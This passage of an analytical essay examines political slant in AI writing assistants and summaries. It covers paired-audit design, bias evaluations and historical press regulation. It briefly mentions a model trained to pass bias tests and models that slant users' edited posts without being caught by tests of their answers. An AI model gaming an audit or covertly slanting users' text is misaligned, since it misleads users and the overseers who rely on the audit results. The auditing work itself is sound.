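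Newspapers leaned towards the views of their own towns, and an AI assistant that tends to agree with people could lean towards the views of each user. An auditor who tested it from only one point of view would miss this. The finding about owners is less likely to apply to AI, because most of these newspapers had a local market to please, whereas an AI company can change what all its users see with one hidden instruction.

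### *Bad News* and its critics

*Bad News* (Glasgow University Media Group, 1976) analysed British television news from the first half of 1975, especially its coverage of industry. It concluded that the news tended to blame strikers and trade unions for Britain's weak economy, and paid less attention to managers and a lack of investment. Broadcasters, unlike newspapers, had a legal duty to be impartial, so the group was in effect accusing them of breaking the law.

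Quinn (2006), in *Research evidence and media bias*, recounts how the academic Martin Harrison published a book in 1985 arguing that the group had passed over evidence that did not fit its conclusions. One reviewer thought much of *Bad News* survived the criticism but agreed that its figures and categories were less reliable than they looked. Harrison, however, had worked from scripts supplied by Independent Television News (ITN), one of the broadcasters the group had criticised. The group compared the scripts with its own recordings and found more than 250 material differences in three stories. Harrison had never asked to see the recordings, and the ITN executive who suggested the project to him had already quarrelled with the group in print.

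Quinn concludes that Harrison was wrong on balance. Quinn was attached to a media unit at the University of Glasgow, so he was not neutral, but the discrepancies in the scripts are hard to explain away.

Better recordings would not have ended the argument, because the researchers had to decide what a fair bulletin would have contained, and people who disagreed about strikes disagreed about that too. If a strike stops a car factory, a bulletin that spends more time on the strike than on years of poor investment may be biased, or it may be reporting that day's news.

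### Using the draft as the baseline

Auditors of AI editing can avoid much of this problem because they can compare the edited text with the draft. When someone asks an assistant only to polish a text, both versions should make the same claims.

An auditor would write pairs of drafts that match in everything except viewpoint. One might read "The council should scrap the Mill Road cycle lane, because it has made the road more dangerous." The other would say the council should keep the lane because it has made the road safer. The auditor would submit each draft in a new session with the same instruction. Graders would then record whether the edit weakened the claim, strengthened it or dropped the reason. Because graders will see which side a draft takes, people from both sides should grade every pair. To test for bias about authors, the auditor would keep the text identical and change only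 the name or job title at the end.

The number of drafts depends on how small a difference the audit needs to detect. Suppose an assistant weakens 50% of the drafts on one side and 51% on the other. If the two sets of drafts are unrelated, the number needed on each side is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.50 and 0.51. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real difference. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 drafts on each side. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a larger difference takes far fewer drafts, about 1,560 on each side for 50% versus 55%.

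Pairing reduces these numbers. Whether an assistant softens a draft depends heavily on its subject, its length and how angry it sounds, and two matched drafts have all of these in common. The auditor can ignore the pairs in which both drafts received the same treatment and look at the rest. The number of pairs needed is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d* ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *d* is the share of pairs in which the assistant weakened one draft and left the other alone. If *d* is 10%, the audit needs about 7,850 pairs, or 15,700 drafts instead of 78,400. If the drafts in each pair have nothing relevant in common, *d* rises to about 50% and the saving disappears.

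The pairs also have to differ from one another. Submitting 80 pairs 100 times each would produce 8,000 comparisons, but on only 80 subjects. An audit that tests 100 topics separately at the 5% level needs a stricter threshold for each topic, because it would otherwise produce about five false alarms on average, even for an assistant with no slant.

### One edit in a thousand

If people made a billion AI edits a day and one in a thousand had a particular fault, such as strengthening an accusation, there would be a million faulty edits a day. Someone who made ten of these edits a day would encounter the fault about once every three months and might well not notice it. An auditor who checked 3,000 edits would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

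Showing that the fault favours one side would take far more work. Suppose 60% of the faulty edits hurt one side of a dispute and 40% hurt the other, a net difference of 200,000 texts a day. Detecting that split with 80% power requires about 194 faulty edits, which means checking about 194,000 edits in all. A company or a well-funded auditor could do this with automated tests, but it is impractical for a person checking their own messages.

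### What the published political tests measure

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published methods for testing their models for political bias. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's came as the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded to range from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and personal opinions. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal questions had the most effect.

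OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% would still be 250,000 responses. Outsiders can't check the estimate because only OpenAI can see the conversations.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests. One request asks a model to argue for a position, or to write a story or joke supporting it, and the other asks for the same thing in support of the opposing position. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. A model's score is the share of pairs in which a grader found both responses similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

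The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on the list. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed 92% of the time. Most pairs were even-handed, though, so two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports that the two models' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked.

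Outside researchers have found more slant by asking people to rate models' answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, covering answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. This is consistent with Anthropic's scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone asks an open question.

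Slant can also vary with the language of the prompt. The AI company Writer tested its own model with 556 sets of matched prompts. Its *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) found no reliable difference in quality between political sides in English, but the model's behaviour varied in other languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applied Anthropic's grading rules across languages, also found that neutrality shifted with the language of the prompt.

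People can still disagree about baselines when a test uses pairs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's tone on pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. People who think one of a pair has the better record will not agree that both deserve the same tone. An editing test avoids this problem because an assistant can polish a speech praising Reagan without judging him.

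### Whether anyone tests editing

Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's covers editing. OpenAI's consists of questions, and Anthropic's consists of tasks that require answers or new text. The closest tests come from universities. Röttger and colleagues included edited paragraphs in their experiments, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that models moved essays in a common direction.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of political slant in editing. The researchers asked language models to improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The posts were for or against abortion, atheism, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after editing.

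Each model shifted opinions in consistent directions, which were mostly the same across models. Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Clinton and Trump, so some of this shift looks like general positivity rather than political slant. The scores come from embeddings, which respond to style as well as claims, and most of the models were small.

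When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for a statement on each topic, the answers only moderately predicted the direction of their edits, with a correlation of .41. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits pushed posts against it. A company's model could therefore pass every test of its answers and still slant the posts it edits.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts, and found that a small bias can grow as it passes through a network. The growth depends on how easily people change their minds. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50 on some question and each edit pulls a post a tenth of the way towards 0.70, so that a post at 0.50 moves to 0.52. In their model, if people give their original opinion a weight of 20% and their neighbours' posts 80%, the average opinion settles at about 0.56. If the weights are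 equal, it settles at about 0.52, so the bias doesn't grow. The eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that people are closer to the second, more stubborn case.

Summaries are easier to audit because the originals are often public. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 American news articles with their summaries in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. On average, the source article supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The summaries toned down about a third of partisan articles and left nearly all neutral ones neutral.

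But they toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how the original articles expressed their views. A summary that drops adjectives removes the slant from an article that uses them to praise a politician, but not from one that lists the politician's failures. Real articles differ in too many ways to settle this, but matched ones could.

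An AI system can also be slanted by serving some parties worse than others. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted party texts in 37 languages. The models predicted texts from far-right and nationalist parties less well than those from social democrats, and this gap correlated with differences in translation quality. A voter who uses an AI translator to read foreign parties' programmes may get a clumsier translation of one programme than of another.

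### Private messages, changing models and closed products

Auditors can't read people's private messages, but they can run a paired audit with invented drafts. These may be tidier than real ones, so it would help if some volunteers donated their own drafts along with the AI's edits.

A model can change before an audit's results come out. LinkedIn offered AI improvements to posts for more than two years, then withdrew the feature shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their study. An auditor should record the date and version of everything tested and test the same pairs again after each update. The auditor should also keep some pairs secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass the test.

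Access is the hardest problem for outside researchers. They usually test a model through the interface for software developers, but an editing button in an email program adds its own hidden instructions, which can change the result. The political economist Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropic's standards of even-handedness don't bind companies that build on its models, so a good score for Claude on even-handedness is weak evidence about an email tool that runs on it.

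Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk, such as an effect on elections. The company must provide the data, including unpublished data, though it can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A simpler route covers public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data.

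Article 40 covers only some AI editing. Google Search, LinkedIn and X are designated, so researchers could request data about AI Overviews or an assistant that rewrites public posts. But the Act doesn't treat email and private messaging as online platforms, which leaves out Gmail, Outlook and private WhatsApp chats. Word, Grammarly and a phone's notification summaries are also left out, because they don't publish users' text. ChatGPT's search function may have enough users to count as a search engine, but that would not obviously cover a request to polish a letter.

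The article also provides access to data that a company already holds, but a phone that summarises messages on the device may send the company none. For a paired audit, researchers need to submit their own drafts to the same model that the public uses, with the same hidden instructions.

X showed how useful this can be when it published the workings of "Explain this post", a feature in which its chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it on posts about abortion and found that Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

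## Competition law, equal access and balance rules

An audit can show that an AI assistant favours one side, but it can't make the company correct the fault. Governments worried about a powerful supplier of news have sometimes used competition law to decide who could get its service and on what terms. They have also written balance rules, which require certain content. The United States has tried both, beginning with the telegraph.

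### The Associated Press and Western Union

After the Civil War, Western Union controlled more than 90% of the telegraph industry. Its closest partner was the AP, then a coalition of regional press associations. *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004) reports that critics called the pair "a double-headed monopoly", although few newspaper readers had heard of the AP.

Western Union carried the Associated Press's news cheaply, and the AP promised never to support a competing telegraph company. According to Lasar (2011), the AP's newspapers also agreed to use no other news agency, and could block new papers in their area from joining. A paper that criticised the AP risked losing access to AP news. When the economist Henry George could not buy AP news for a San Francisco paper, he started his own news service, and Western Union cut it off from the only telegraph cable to the West.

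The alliance became notorious after the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat Samuel Tilden won more votes than the Republican Rutherford Hayes, but both parties claimed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. A special commission eventually gave all three states to Hayes, which made him president. Democrats nicknamed the agency the "Hayessociated Press".

Part of the story is well documented. On the morning after the 1876 election, John Reid, managing editor of the *New York Times*, a member of the Associated Press (AP), urged Republican leaders to tell their colleagues in the disputed states not to concede. The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876* adds that he took the telegrams to Western Union and charged them to the *Times*. The Republican Daniel Sickles had already sent similar telegrams during the night, according to Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election*, so the plan did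 not depend on Reid. William Henry Smith, the AP's agent in the Midwest, was a friend of Hayes and worked for his election.

The most serious accusation is that Western Union secretly gave Smith the Democrats' telegrams during the dispute. Lasar states this as fact but cites no document from the time. He also calls Smith "Henry Nash Smith", the name of a twentieth-century literary scholar, and dates Henry George's dispute with the AP about ten years too late.

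Telegrams did leak later. Western Union handed many of them to a Senate committee with a Republican chairman, then destroyed most of them when they came back. Some survived, and in October 1878, a year and a half into Hayes's presidency, the Republican *New York Tribune* published coded messages showing that Democrats had tried to bribe the officials counting the votes. According to American Heritage, a House committee set up by Democrats found no substantial evidence against Hayes himself. Nobody has shown that the AP's coverage changed the result, which state officials and the commission decided after the voting was over.

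Attempts to regulate the alliance mostly failed. The Telegraph Act of 1866 let competitors build lines along postal roads, but Western Union remained dominant. Between 1870 and 1910, Congress considered 96 bills and resolutions on the subject and received 48 committee reports, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. Western Union had powerful friends, and newspapers that depended on the AP had little reason to support regulation. In 1874, a Senate inquiry complained that Western Union had made the AP oppose its competitors and had then cited the newspapers as evidence that nobody wanted a change.

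In 1910 Congress made telegraph companies common carriers, which must serve all customers on equal terms. The law did not affect the Associated Press, whose members could still refuse to share their news with a competitor.

### How the Supreme Court opened the AP

By the 1940s the AP was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) sets out the by-laws that protected them. The AP could supply news only to its members, and members could not give their own local news to anyone else. The board could admit an applicant free of charge if it had no local competitor in the AP. If a competitor objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members. The applicant also had to share any exclusive news service with the competitor on request, and pay 10% of what the AP had charged members in that market since 1900. For a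 new morning paper in New York, this payment came to more than $1.4 million.

An older version required a four-fifths vote. Blanchard (1987) found in *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit* that only six of the 100 applications that faced a possible veto between 1900 and 1928 succeeded.

The government sued the Associated Press in 1942, after its members refused to admit the *Chicago Sun*. Marshall Field had founded the *Sun* to support President Roosevelt and compete with Robert McCormick's *Chicago Tribune*, which opposed the president. Field had helped pay for Roosevelt's 1940 campaign, and Roosevelt personally approved the lawsuit, so McCormick had some reason to see it as political.

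The Supreme Court ruled that the by-laws illegally restrained trade. The AP argued that other agencies existed and that anyone could read its news by buying a member's paper. Justice Hugo Black replied that competitors can break the law by jointly withholding a service even if it isn't indispensable. He also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the by-laws, writing that "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some."

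The AP had to stop members from blocking competitors or setting conditions for their admission. It could still choose and word its stories as it liked, and the ruling did not require any newspaper to print them. Black noted that the only compulsion to print came from the AP's own by-laws, which required members to publish some of its news. Even if the government had sued to help a friend, it gained no control over what the AP wrote about Roosevelt.

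Justice Owen Roberts dissented, warning that the decision could be a first step towards state control of the press. Daniel Crane explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* that Black applied the same rules to newspapers as to tiles or lumber and avoided giving the government a special mission to promote diverse news.

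McCormick failed to persuade Congress to overturn the ruling, and Blanchard concludes that the AP emerged stronger than before. The *Sun* could now print the same agency copy as the *Tribune*, which made it a stronger competitor but did not give Chicago readers a different account of the world. In 1958 the AP's two American competitors merged, and by 1966 Mr. Gates's paper subscribed only to the AP.

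Equal access also could not reverse the decline in competition between newspapers. Lebovic (2023) reports in *Anti-Monopoly in the Media Industries* that the number of American cities with competing daily papers had already fallen from 689 in 1910 to 288 in 1930. Advertisers preferred the largest paper in town, and smaller ones ran out of money.

### The Fairness Doctrine

Broadcasters needed a licence, so the government could attach conditions. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, though not equal time.

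The leading case began in 1964, when a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could require a licence holder to share its frequency. It also put listeners' rights above the broadcaster's.

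In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court was again unanimous but reached the opposite result for newspapers, and its opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. A Florida law required newspapers to give political candidates free space to answer their attacks. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space after the *Herald* criticised him. The Court accepted that owners and wire agencies had become very powerful, but held that the government could not make an editor print something. It added that an editor who had to give space to replies might avoid controversy.

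The Fairness Doctrine was also open to political abuse. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that the Democratic Party had helped Cook and had encouraged complaints against right-wing stations, hoping to make their programmes too expensive to broadcast.

The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing that it discouraged the discussion it was supposed to promote. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in 1997 by counting radio formats. The share of AM stations with news, talk or public affairs formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, as one would expect if the doctrine had made controversial subjects risky.

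But AM stations had other reasons to change. Music listeners were moving to FM for its better sound, and satellites had made it cheap to broadcast one talk show nationwide. Rush Limbaugh's national programme began in 1988. Satellites could also explain why FM stations added some news and talk, which the loss of music listeners cannot. The count also measures how much talk stations broadcast, not whether listeners heard more than one side. It is fairly good evidence that the doctrine did not increase discussion, but weak evidence about balance.

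### The dispute over Western news agencies

In the 1970s many developing countries complained that four Western agencies, the AP, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied most of the world's foreign news. They said the agencies covered them mainly during coups and disasters. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, set up a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, recommended helping poorer countries build their own media and news agencies, and condemned censorship.

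Western governments and publishers feared that some of the report's supporters, including the Soviet Union, wanted to license journalists and control news crossing their borders. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later, although both also had other complaints about how it was run. Meanwhile, a group of non-aligned countries had begun to exchange stories through a shared pool. The complaint about concentration was reasonable, but most of the pool's copy came from government agencies, and few editors elsewhere wanted it in place of a commercial agency's news.

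### Whether an AI company's edits are its own speech

The modern counterpart of *Tornillo* is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company makes protected editorial choices when it applies its own standards to a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to achieve a better balance of views.

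The Court left the legal position of AI unclear. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. An instruction to soften insults looks like an editorial standard because somebody at the company chose it, but it is harder to call a slant anyone's opinion if it emerged in training and nobody at the company knows about it.

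A writing assistant raises another problem, because its user also has a right to free speech. A law dictating how an assistant may phrase a letter to a senator would affect the letter writer as well as the company. Companies may also hesitate to call their edits protected speech, because doing so would make it harder to argue in a libel case that the words were the user's.

### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

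On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. Contracts must make compliance a condition, and suppliers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report problems. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results. The order appears to remain in force.

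The order leaves private customers free to buy what they like, and a government has to tell suppliers what it wants. Companies can also comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models, which would help anyone trying to find out why an assistant softens complaints. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological "dogma" and offers no conservative equivalent. A company that wants government contracts may therefore avoid whatever it thinks officials will dislike, as the reporters Breed studied learned to avoid what their publishers disliked. If the company sells the same model to everyone, this affects its other customers too.

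### Competition cases over AI summaries

American publishers have tried to use competition law against Google's AI Overviews. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, argued that Google was abusing its monopoly in search. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Penske complained that publishers could get visitors from Google's search results only if they also supplied material for AI summaries and training. Lawyers call this kind of forced exchange reciprocal dealing. Penske also complained that the summaries then kept readers from visiting publishers' sites.

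Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that he found the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. According to *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026), Mehta accepted that publishers were suffering, but federal law did not cover everything they objected to. In March he had dismissed a similar case brought by two small newspaper publishers, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers' antitrust case against Google*.

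The AP's by-laws were a written agreement among more than a thousand publishers to keep competitors out. Google sets its own terms, and American law gives a company acting alone much more freedom to choose how it deals with others. The 1945 ruling is therefore less useful against a dominant AI company than it might seem.

European regulators can act without proving such an agreement. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' material for its AI summaries on unfair terms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already given Google's search business, including AI Overviews, a special status that lets the regulator set rules of conduct for it. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their material out of the summaries and still appear in ordinary search results.

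An opt-out would give publishers something to bargain with, but it would not make the summaries more accurate. It could make them worse if careful newspapers withdrew and careless websites stayed.

### A choice of editors in email and phones

The nearest equivalent of opening the AP would be letting people choose which AI model edits text in their email program or phone. Someone whose assistant kept adding exaggerations could switch to another without changing their email address. A new company could compete on accuracy without building its own phone first.

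Existing rules only partly provide for equal access. In September 2025, in the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant. Forrester's *The Remedy That Wasn't* explains that Google can still pay for placement, but Apple and Samsung can also make deals with its competitors. A ban on exclusive deals does little when a company builds an assistant into its own product, as Google does with Gmail.

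The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest phone platforms to let competitors use certain features. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify how Google must give competitors access to the Android features that Gemini uses. But the Commission decided in 2023 not to apply the Act to Gmail or Outlook.com, so the Act does not require either service to offer a choice of writing assistant.

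The case most like the AP's involves the messaging app WhatsApp. In late 2025 Meta barred competing general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service but kept its own assistant in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened its own case. These cases concern chatbots that people write to, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that kept other AI editing tools out of the message box.

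A menu of models would probably change less than its supporters hope, because many people never use one. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied a similar problem with search engines in an experiment published in 2025. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only about one percentage point. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back. A third of those they paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. This suggests that the default matters more than the menu and that people judge an alternative better after using it. Regulators could require companies to offer a trial of another assistant, or limit how long a paid default can last.

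Even when users actively choose a model, competition may not make edits more faithful, because models from different companies often write alike and people often like an edit that overstates their opinion. Lee, who was accused of theft because of an edit by the neighbour's phone, has no say in which software the neighbour uses. Choosing another model also reduces privacy if it means sending messages to another company, although that model could run on the phone instead.

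### What a neutrality duty would control

Legislators could instead require every AI editor to be neutral. The objection is that this would give the state control over wording. Someone would have to decide whether "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" is the neutral phrase, and that person would probably work for the government. The party in power could then influence millions of private letters, including letters criticising it. Even if nobody were punished, a vague rule would give companies good reason to make every political message bland, much as the Court in *Tornillo* expected editors to avoid controversy. The history of the Fairness Doctrine suggests that political parties would also use complaints to harass their opponents.

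Supporters of a neutrality duty can answer that companies already control the wording. A company can give its assistant a hidden political instruction, and users cannot vote the company out. Under a public rule, people at least know what the assistant should do, and they can challenge the rule in court. Competition is also slow to correct a slant that users do not notice.

Using the draft as the baseline, as an audit of editing would, can also make the duty much narrower. The assistant would have to keep the draft's claims and treat both sides' drafts alike. In a draft about immigration, for example, it would leave "undocumented" or "illegal" as written unless the user asked for a different tone. An official could enforce that without taking a side on immigration.

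This narrower duty answers most of the objection, but officials could still abuse it by testing only the topics that matter to their party. An independent auditor that drew topics at random and published its results would make this harder. Common carrier law offers another useful rule, which is that a company that polishes letters for one side of a dispute should not refuse to polish similar letters for the other.

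The narrower duty works less well for summaries, which have to leave something out. An official who ruled that a summary of a strike gave too little space to the union would be making the same kind of judgement as a newspaper editor. The law can more safely require that a summary not contradict its source or add an accusation the source doesn't make, and leave emphasis to companies and their users.
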